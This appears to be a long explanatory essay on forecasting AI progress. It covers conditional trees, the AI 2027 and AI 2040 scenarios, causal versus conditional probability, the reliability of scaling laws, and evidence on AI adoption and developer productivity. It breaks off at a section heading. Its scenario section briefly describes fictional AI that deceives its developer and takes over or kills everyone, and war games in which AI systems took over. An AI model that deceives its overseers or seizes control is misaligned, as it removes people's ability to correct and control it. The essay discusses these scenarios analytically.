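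The best policy still depends on probability, though much less than one might expect. If p is the chance of rapid progress, the average costs of the three policies are 40p, 12 − 2p and 3 + 13p billion dollars. The small programme is cheapest on average when p is between about 11% and 60%, so an economist who puts the chance at 14% and an AI researcher who puts it at 50% can support the same policy. Someone who is confident that the chance is only 2% should prefer no programme, and a rule that ignores probability gives that person no reason to change their mind.

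### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to identify the near-term events that are most informative about a distant one. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified networks of questions in which the answer to one changes the probability of another. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public question series based on the study, 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled general forecasters took part between May 2022 and October 2023. The final question was whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. The institute then published the four nearer-term questions that were most informative about that outcome.

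To see how to choose such questions, suppose a forecaster gives some AI catastrophe a 10% chance by 2100. She can ask about one of three events that might happen by 2030, and she has estimated the chance of catastrophe with and without each.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it does not | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament passes an AI safety law | 50% | 12% | 8% | 0.0004 |
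| An AI system kills over 1,000 people | 5% | 50% | 7.9% | 0.0084 |
| AI does AI research without human help | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.0100 |

The last column is the average squared change in her forecast once she learns the answer. If q is the chance of the event, a and b are the chances of catastrophe with and without it, and p is her present forecast, then

value = q(a − p)² + (1 − q)(b − p)²

She also expects the answer to improve her Brier score on the final question by this amount. She should therefore ask about AI research rather than the accident or the law. The deadly accident would change her mind most, but it is so unlikely that she would probably learn little by waiting for it. The law has an even chance of passing, but it would barely alter her forecast.

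Trees also help people find out why they disagree. As *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests, one forecaster can use another's conditions and put in her own probabilities. If her answer is close to the other's, they probably disagreed about which conditions mattered. If it isn't, they can see which probabilities account for the difference.

Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the conditional-trees study, has also proposed combining forecasting with scenario planning. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes his suggestion, made with Peter Scoblic, that planners write clusters of short-term questions whose answers give early signs of which scenario is emerging. Some scenarios already contain claims suited to such questions. In the "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, a shortage of data limits progress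 and models still make basic reasoning mistakes in 2026. Forecasters can put probabilities on claims like these and be scored on them soon afterwards.

### AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project has published two long scenarios that look similar but make different kinds of claim. In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company builds AI systems that take over its research during 2027. The company is racing China, and it finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, it slows down and keeps control of its AI, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

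*AI 2027* introduces its story as "our best guess" about what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. The introduction, which *The AI 2027 Report* (2025) reproduces, lists trend extrapolations, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI among the story's sources. *AI 2027* is therefore an unconditional forecast of one path until the story divides into endings that are conditional on what the company decides.

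The best guess about how AI will develop can still be very unlikely to come true. If a thousand paths are possible, the most likely one might have only a 1% chance. *AI 2027* is therefore better judged by its main claims, such as the order in which AI systems gain abilities, than by whether every event in it happens.

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* on July 9, 2026, and its announcement describes the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to prevent AI from rapidly taking over AI research. AI would have far surpassed humans in 2030 without the agreement, but instead does so in 2040. AI companies publish their research methods, other firms and countries catch up, and each side can destroy the other's newer data centres if the deal collapses. Governments pause development in the mid-to-late 2030s, when AI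 is better than the best human experts, and resume after researchers have learned to make more powerful systems safe.

Even in this slowdown, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and governments limit economic growth to one doubling a year.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo said that the story's main policies are recommendations and that, by default, everything else is a prediction of what would happen if governments adopted them. For example, governments in the story pay their citizens a dividend and foreigners a smaller one. The authors would like foreigners to receive more, but think this is what governments would probably do.

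*AI 2040* combines a conditional prediction, that the world would probably avoid the worst outcomes if governments adopted the policies in Plan A, with a value judgement that governments should adopt them. It also makes an unconditional forecast, giving a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 4% to 17% that governments adopt such a plan and the world avoids catastrophe.

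### Scenarios that people read as predictions

Readers often drop the conditions from a scenario. In an article about Plan A, Semafor described *AI 2027* as a "gloomy prediction" that humanity would not survive if AI progress continued unchecked, and did not mention the ending in which people survive. This matters because people act on such stories, and millions have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance.

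Climate scientists have long had the same problem of readers mistaking scenarios for predictions. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that researchers and journalists had often treated the highest emissions path as "business as usual", although its designers had meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. When scientists give no probabilities, readers tend to supply their own, and they remember the most dramatic scenario most easily.

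Adding events to a scenario lowers the chance that all of it will come true, but the added detail makes it feel more likely. If a scenario has twenty steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In an experiment from the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although the two events together could not be more likely than the break in relations alone.

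Stories are also biased toward futures that readers can follow. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reviewer placed *AI 2040* halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty, and expected the real future to be harder for people to understand and relate to than the one in the text.

Scenario writers can reply that they never meant the whole story to be probable. A fire drill is useful even though a real fire is unlikely to start in the same room at the same minute. Working through the details may also raise questions that a general statement would hide, such as who inspects a data centre and what happens if they find something wrong. Kokotajlo quotes "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". These are good reasons to write *AI 2040*, but not to quote its 8% employment figure as a forecast.

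### Likelihood in the choice of scenarios

Scenario planners have to judge probabilities, because they have to decide which futures to leave out. Hobbs and colleagues included a future in which AI stays at roughly the level of late 2025. The Government Office for Science published its scenarios four months later, and even in the slowest of them AI becomes substantially more capable than it was in 2026. The office also lists "AI capabilities will continue to increase" among its key findings. That is an unconditional forecast, although the office describes the scenarios as "not predictions". Sarma and colleagues consider another long slump in AI research plausible but do not develop a scenario for it.

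Because none of the five British scenarios has progress stopping, a department that tests its policy against them will not learn how the policy performs in that case. Listing five scenarios side by side also makes them look equally likely, which nobody has claimed. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their four scenarios, but a minister with a limited budget would want to know that most of the performance levels their experts expected matched the middle two, slower progress and continued progress.

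Advocates of scenarios reasonably reply that judging a future plausible enough to prepare for requires much less precision than giving it a 14% chance, and that people who disagree about the probability can often agree on which futures to prepare for. A rough judgement may be enough, as in the retraining example, where the best policy was the same for any probability between 11% and 60%.

Plan A shows when a conditional scenario is not enough. In July, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, but the deal in the story begins in 2029. By his estimate, there was about an even chance that the governments in the story would act too late. He now wishes Plan A had shown the United States regulating its own companies first, partly because there may be less time than people think. His dated forecast influenced which policy he would recommend.

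### Conditional probability and causal effect

P(Y | X), the probability of Y given X, measures how likely Y is in cases where X happens, not what effect X has on Y. In the earlier table, the forecaster put the chance of catastrophe at 12% if Parliament passed a safety law and 8% if it did not. Those numbers could be correct even if the law made everyone safer, so they don't show that the law was dangerous.

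Suppose she thinks that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that Parliament has an 80% chance of passing the law if progress is fast but only 20% if it is slow, because fast progress alarms people. Her estimates of catastrophe are:

| AI progress | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 14% | 20% |
| Slow | 4% | 5% |

The law lowers the risk in both rows. But four fifths of the cases with the law involve fast progress, so the chance of catastrophe given the law is 0.8 × 14% + 0.2 × 4% = 12%. Only a fifth of the cases without the law do, so the chance of catastrophe without it is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%.

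To find the effect of the law, she has to compare the same mixture of fast and slow progress with and without it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of Y when someone brings X about as P(Y | do(X)). If F stands for the speed of progress, and nothing else influences both the law and the risk, then

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, F) × P(F)

whereas the ordinary conditional probability uses P(F | X) in place of P(F). With fast and slow progress equally likely, the risk is 9% if Parliament passes the law and 12.5% if it doesn't. The law reduces the risk by 3.5 percentage points, although the conditional probabilities differ by 4 points in the opposite direction.

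An observer who hears that Parliament has passed the law should raise her estimate from 10% to 12%, because the news suggests that progress is fast. A member of Parliament deciding how to vote should use the 9% and the 12.5%. Conditional trees are designed for the observer. Sarma and colleagues want to help the member of Parliament, so the conditional questions they recommend have to be about the effects of actions.

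Scenario writers can set up the right comparison by describing one world and changing only the policy, as British departments can do with the Government Office for Science's scenarios. They still need evidence about how much difference the policy would make. Nobody can run a controlled trial of a treaty between the United States and China, so the AI Futures Project has used games in which people play out a slowdown. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about two of these games ended the same way. The players restricted computing power so severely that they made little progress on safety for several years, then a new administration removed the limits and AI systems took over. These games illustrated one way a slowdown could fail, but games with a few players cannot establish how often governments would make the same mistake.

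## How well predictions about scaling have been tested

Scaling laws are the best-tested conditional predictions in AI because a developer can train hundreds of small models, predict how a much larger one will perform, and then train it. Nobody can run a similar trial of a treaty. To predict effects on society from compute, a forecaster needs to know how training compute affects the model's error, how that error affects test scores, and how test scores relate to useful work. The evidence for these relationships gets weaker at each step.

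### From compute to loss

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed this formula for it:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

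- L is the loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens the model trains on.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the loss approaches the floor.

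Training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations (FLOP), so with a fixed number of operations, a developer can increase the model's size (N) only by training it on less data (D).

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives the best available constants: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Suppose a developer starts with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and uses any extra compute to increase both numbers by the same factor.

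| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 | 14.6% |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 | 15.5% |

Ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor, but only 2.7% of the total loss. The last column is a geometric mean and cannot exceed 16.2%. The table does not show whether the larger model could do anything new.

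### Kaplan's formula and its correction

An earlier set of formulas had no floor on loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cut loss by about 11%. They knew the curve had to flatten eventually, but saw no sign of it in their data. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies get an exponent of about 0.05 if they leave out the floor. Such a formula fits well over a limited range, but it implies that every further tenfold increase in compute will cut loss by the same 11%.

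Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers with ten times the compute to make their model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large an adjustment the model makes at each training step. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run and measured the loss partway through. A model stopped partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule was short from the start, so training on less data looked less effective than it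 was. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of benchmarks, and beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The test was demanding because Chinchilla's training run used about 190 times as much compute as the largest of the nine fixed budgets in their experiments. But it only checked their prediction of which model would be better, which is easier to predict than the exact loss.

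Predictions of the exact loss were less reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the original constants did not fit them well. Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants, and its fitting software had stopped too early. The published uncertainty was also far too small, since results that precise would have required about 600,000 training runs. The faulty fit implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected fit implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team had used based on its other two methods.

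For a model of Chinchilla's size, the scaling law's original constants (before rounding) give a loss of 1.921, and the corrected constants give 1.974. This difference of 0.053 is as large as the reduction in loss that the corrected constants give for ten times the compute. The original constants give a reduction of 0.067, which differs by only 0.014. A scaling law is therefore more reliable for comparing two models than for predicting the loss of either.

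The main advice has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes as compute grows, because α and β are nearly equal. But the constants do not carry over to every kind of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the formula to models that refine a whole passage in stages instead of writing it token by token. The best model size and amount of data again grew at similar rates, but these models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Hoffmann's rule recommends.

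The best model size may also depend on the training data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that, for Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann's results imply a best size of 40 billion parameters on one dataset and 73 billion on another. The faulty fit produced the lower figure, so it surely explains some of the gap.

### Predicting runs outside the fitted range

A formula with five adjustable constants can match past results yet fail to predict new ones. Researchers check for this by fitting the formula to small runs and comparing its predictions with the results of larger runs.

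Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted Hoffmann's formula to runs of up to 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and predicted runs with up to 1,000 times as much compute. The predictions were good up to about 20 times the fitted range and got worse quickly from about 100 times. They report errors as Huber loss. If they used the same settings as Besiroglu, whose method they followed, these errors correspond to an average of roughly 1% on the fitted runs and 9% on the larger runs. They found the same pattern in Hoffmann's own data.

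Their alternative formula, which imitates the steps of training, had errors of about 3% on both sets by the same conversion. It fit the small runs less closely than Hoffmann's formula but predicted the large ones better, so a close fit is a poor guide to how well a scaling law extrapolates. Similarly, in *Skaling* (2026), Hoffmann's formula had an R² of 0.995 on one set of training runs, where 1 is a perfect match, but its errors were about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it.

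The most famous test covered a much wider gap in compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute, b is negative and c is a floor on the loss. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI writes that the prediction had "high accuracy" and plots the result, but gives no numerical error.

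| Test | Compute used for fitting | Compute predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Fixed budgets of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 190 times as much | Correctly predicted that the smaller model would be better |
| OpenAI, GPT-4's loss | Up to 1/10,000 of GPT-4's | 10,000 times as much | Close on a chart, no figure given |
| Li and Maddison, Hoffmann's formula | Up to 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | Up to 1,000 times as much | Average error of roughly 9% |

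OpenAI may have succeeded over a wider gap because its task was easier. It used one training method, which it had designed to behave predictably at different scales, and needed to predict only one model. Li and Maddison predicted many combinations of size and data, including inefficient ones, from very small runs. Selection may also play a part, since a company is more likely to publish a prediction that came true. Still, OpenAI relied on this method for an expensive training run, and the prediction could easily have been wrong.

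### From loss to test scores

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, based on the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It registered the predictions before GPT-4's training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI shows on a chart, and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

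The method works only if researchers can measure a success rate in small models. If a small model fails a problem in all of a thousand attempts, they know only that its success rate is probably below about 0.3%, which is too little to extrapolate from. So OpenAI limited its predictions to problems that small models could sometimes solve. Forecasters of transformative AI most want to know about abilities that current models lack entirely, and the method does not work for those.

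Even when small models can do a task, the score may not follow the loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They found that this happens because the loss depends on how much probability the model gives the right answer, while the score depends on whether that answer gets more probability than each wrong one.

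Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 2% to the right answer and 1% to the most tempting wrong one, with the rest spread over words that are not among the options, so it picks the right answer. A larger model assigns 4% to the right answer and 5% to the wrong one. The loss on the right answer is lower for the larger model, 3.2 instead of 3.9, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

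Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely models' results on each test question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a school science test, the log-probability of the right answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they instead measured the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, that figure fell to 40%, and it fell further when they marked answers as right or wrong. These results are for single questions, and some of the noise averages out over a whole test. But they show that a forecaster also needs to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change, which the loss formula doesn't cover.

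Scores on some whole tests also change irregularly as loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relationship between loss and score in only 18, or 39%. In the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear pattern.

Some of these irregularities depended on how researchers ran the test. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had used, and found differently shaped trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose smoothly with one group's method but went up and down with the other's, which offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group saw no pattern because its models were too similar. Changing the text used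 to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training datasets seemed better.

Lourie and colleagues classified the shapes of curves and did not predict the performance of new models, so these results don't show how large a forecast's errors would be. They also acknowledge that better methods may solve some of the problems. But in their sample, a forecaster who assumed that a task's score would follow the loss would have been wrong more often than right.

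*Retrospective on GPT predictions after the release of GPT-4* describes one attempt to predict a benchmark score from compute. A forecaster outside OpenAI used a prediction of GPT-4's loss to predict that the model would score 79.4% on MMLU, about 4 points above the previous record of 75.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, about 11 points above the record.

### Forecasting scores from other scores

In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed a way around this problem, called observational scaling laws. They collected the scores of many existing models on several tests instead of training new models. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and a single number for each model, the first principal component, accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores. A forecaster can estimate this number for a model and use it to predict the model's score on another test.

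The last step uses an S-shaped curve, because a score cannot go below 0% or above 100%:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this model, the log-odds of a test score rise linearly with general capability. If a forecaster overestimates the log-odds by 0.5, the forecast will be 62% when the true score is 50%, but 97% when the true score is 95%. A forecast can therefore look accurate just because the test has become too easy.

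Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of making such forecasts. They divided 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the older models and predicted how well the best of the newer ones would score on six tests. Some methods predicted the score directly. Others first predicted either the general number or an Elo rating, which comes from people choosing the better of two models' answers, and then used it to predict the score. The table gives typical errors (root mean square) in percentage points.

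| Route to the score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through an Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the general number | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate method started from the release date. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. The date itself has no effect on what a model can do, so a forecaster who uses it assumes that developers will keep adding compute and improving algorithms about as quickly as before. The best method here therefore extrapolates a trend. The forecasts covered only a few leading models, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

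Pimpale and colleagues then used the date and the Elo rating to forecast scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI agents fix bugs in real software. They used the date partly because most leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use. They forecast 54% for models with simple tools and 87% for models with the best available tools. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was probably about six points too high, which is within the method's usual error.

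The gap between 54% and 87% is a problem for anyone forecasting from training compute, because a model's score also depends on the tools it is given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on this test with Pimpale's simple set of tools and 62.2% with the best public set, though its training compute was the same in both cases.

### Reinforcement learning and compute spent on answers

The formulas above cover the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which they have a model attempt problems and adjust it when it gets them right. Researchers have tested predictions about reinforcement learning over a much smaller range.

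Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of chip time on such experiments for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 hours of one run and used it to predict the model's success rate up to 100,000 hours. The run followed the curve closely. But the prediction extended to only twice the fitted range, compared with 10,000 times for GPT-4's loss, and the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems. Success rates also levelled off at different values for different training recipes, so a curve fitted to one recipe cannot be used for another.

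Developers can also use more compute while a model is answering. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The share of problems solved rose smoothly over a ten-thousandfold range in the number of attempts. On a version of SWE-bench, one model solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. This works for software because a computer can run tests to find the right attempt, but for work such as drafting contracts, a person would have to read every attempt.

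### From test scores to useful work

A high score on one test does not guarantee a high score on a similar one. GPT-4 solved 67% of HumanEval's programming problems, but only 3 of 45 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode. OpenAI described it as less capable than humans in many real-world situations, although it scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR compared an AI model's test results with the usefulness of its code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the automatic tests. METR's reviewers judged that none of the passing attempts could be added to the projects without further work, because of problems such as missing documentation or poor-quality code. Newer models may do better, but the example shows why a forecaster cannot assume that a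 model with a 38% test score can do 38% of the work.

The closest thing to a scaling law for useful work comes from the economist Ali Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), in which 300 professional translators did 1,800 tasks with the help of 13 language models trained with different amounts of compute. For every tenfold increase in compute, the translators finished 12.3% faster and got somewhat better grades for quality. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would cut the time for a task by about a third, since 0.877³ is about 0.67.

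Merali's experiment directly measured the effect a forecaster cares about, instead of loss or test scores. But he fitted a relationship to existing models and did not test whether it held for a much larger one. Translation is also unusually close to what language models learn in training, and each translator worked on a short task that someone else had chosen and defined. There is therefore no reason to expect the same 12.3% for running a laboratory or managing a building site.

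Tests also stop being useful before anyone can learn much about how scores relate to work. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often become too easy within two years of release, and that test questions have leaked into the training data of many models. Suppose researchers spend three years measuring how much time firms save with models that score 60%, 70% and 80% on a test. By then, the newest models may all score above 95%, and the test can no longer distinguish a useful improvement from a trivial one.

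### Which of these relationships are laws

Popper required a law to hold wherever its conditions are met. The relationship between compute and loss has this form because it does not depend on the year, and anyone who trains a model with the same design, data and method should get about the same result. It has passed tests that could have refuted it, but its conditions are narrow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a "local empirical model" because different experiments give different slopes. AI researchers usually find the limits of a scaling law only by training a model outside them.

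The relationship between loss and test score is also conditional. It works well for some tasks, but nobody can reliably state its conditions in advance. Researchers can say afterwards that 18 of 46 tasks were predictable, but a forecaster needs to know beforehand whether a particular task is one of them. The loss-score relationship is best described as a set of local regularities, some of which may turn out to be laws. The relationship between release date and score is only a trend, even when it gives the best forecasts, because it holds only while developers keep progressing at a similar pace.

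Researchers have measured how test scores relate to useful work in a few settings, but they have not established a general formula and used it to predict what a much more capable model would do for its users. So a developer can use tested results to predict that ten times the compute will reduce a model's loss by about 0.05, but not that the model will then be able to do a scientist's job.

Ajeya Cotra's model depended on that second kind of prediction, because it used a threshold of effective compute above which AI would be transformative. The success of scaling laws supports her assumption that more compute makes models better at predicting text, but is almost no evidence of where the threshold lies. The AI Futures Project avoids deriving abilities from loss by starting from time horizons or coding uplift, but its forecasts then depend on the trend in those measures.

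## How well predictions about deployment and its effects have been tested

Forecasters usually rely on a chain of conditional predictions to get from AI's capabilities to its effects on society. If AI can do a task, firms will use it for that task. If they use it, the work will go faster. Faster work will mean more output, and more output per worker will change how many people firms employ. Researchers have tested each of these predictions, mostly on programmers, who adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work.

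### From capability to use

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI every two weeks. According to EIG, a think tank in Washington, the share that used AI to produce goods or services rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in "any business function", which includes marketing and bookkeeping, and the figure rose to 17.3%. Most of that jump came from the change in wording, so the two series shouldn't be joined in one chart. According to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, the figure for all businesses on the new question was 24.6% in the survey that ended on October 4, 2026.

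Large firms use AI more than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025 and that these firms had 32% of all employees. The 32% counts everyone who worked at those firms, whether or not they used AI themselves.

Short trends in these data can mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census figures that appeared to show adoption slowing at large companies. The survey question changed soon afterward, so nobody can tell whether the slowdown was real. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated the chart a year later and found that adoption had risen steadily since the change, to 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees.

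Businesses can also use AI without reorganising around it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses, in which 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, similarly found that among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

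Firms can take years to start using AI for a task it can already do. AI could draft a decent advertisement in 2023, yet in autumn 2026 about three quarters of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they were not using AI. The prediction that firms will use AI for a task once it can do it may be true if they have long enough, but without a time limit it cannot be used to compute a date.

### From use to faster work

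The best evidence on speed comes from randomised trials. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, covers 16 experienced developers working on large software projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each task. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

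Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the same developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, an error of almost 40 percentage points. METR cautions that the result applies to experts working on mature projects with high standards, using the tools of early 2025.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. The AI Futures Project quotes these results as speedups of 1.2x (1/0.82) and 1.04x (1/0.96).

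METR calls these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

Suppose, for example, that AI cuts the time for ordinary tasks by 10% and the time for tasks that developers hold back from the trial by 80%, and that the held-back tasks would take up 30% of their working time without AI. The trial would find a 10% cut, or a speedup of about 1.1x. Across all tasks, the work would take 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 of the time it takes without AI, which is a 31% cut, or a speedup of about 1.45x. Nobody knows the real numbers. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's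 late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to allow for the missing tasks and developers. Using values that deliberately favoured a large effect, it estimated a speedup of 20%, compared with 6% in the data as a whole.

Surveys give much higher figures. The 4x that Anthropic's technical staff reported is a geometric mean comparing work with Claude Mythos Preview to work with no AI. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. In its own survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median worker claimed to be 3 times as fast but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording.

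| Who | What they compared | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 16 open-source developers, early 2025 | Time on tasks chosen in advance | 0.84x |
| 47 newly recruited developers, from August 2025 | The same | 1.04x |
| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | The same | 1.2x |
| 349 technical workers, early 2026 | Own estimate of value produced | 1.4x to 2x |
| 349 technical workers, early 2026 | Own estimate of speed | 3x |
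| About 130 Anthropic staff, 2026 | Own estimate of productivity | 4x |

Part of the difference comes from what people count. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 30 of them on her usual work, which would have taken 45 hours without AI. In the other 10 she makes dashboards and side tools that would have taken 75 hours without AI. The whole week's work would then have taken 120 hours, so she can truthfully say that she works 3 times as fast. But she would never have spent 75 hours making those tools by hand. If they are worth as much to her as 11 hours of her usual work done without AI, she produces 56 hours' worth of value (45 + 11) in 40 hours, a speedup of 1.4x. A trial limited to her usual work in that same week would find 1.5x.

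People also misjudge their own speed, as METR's first trial showed. METR's trials lost the most enthusiastic AI users, while its survey probably attracted them, since only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew that the first trial's participants had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. The tools had improved between the trials and the surveys, so some of the difference in results is surely real.

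Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts Anthropic's 4x productivity figure. The post's best guess, given with low confidence, is that without AI, employees would have to do everything about 1.55 times as fast for the company to be equally well off. Anthropic doesn't treat the 4x as a measure of research progress, and estimates that overall progress has less than doubled in speed.

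The direction of the effect is now fairly well established for programmers who use recent tools, but estimates of its size differ by a factor of three or four. This makes them a weak basis for conditional predictions about software, and a weaker one for predictions about other work.

### From faster work to more output

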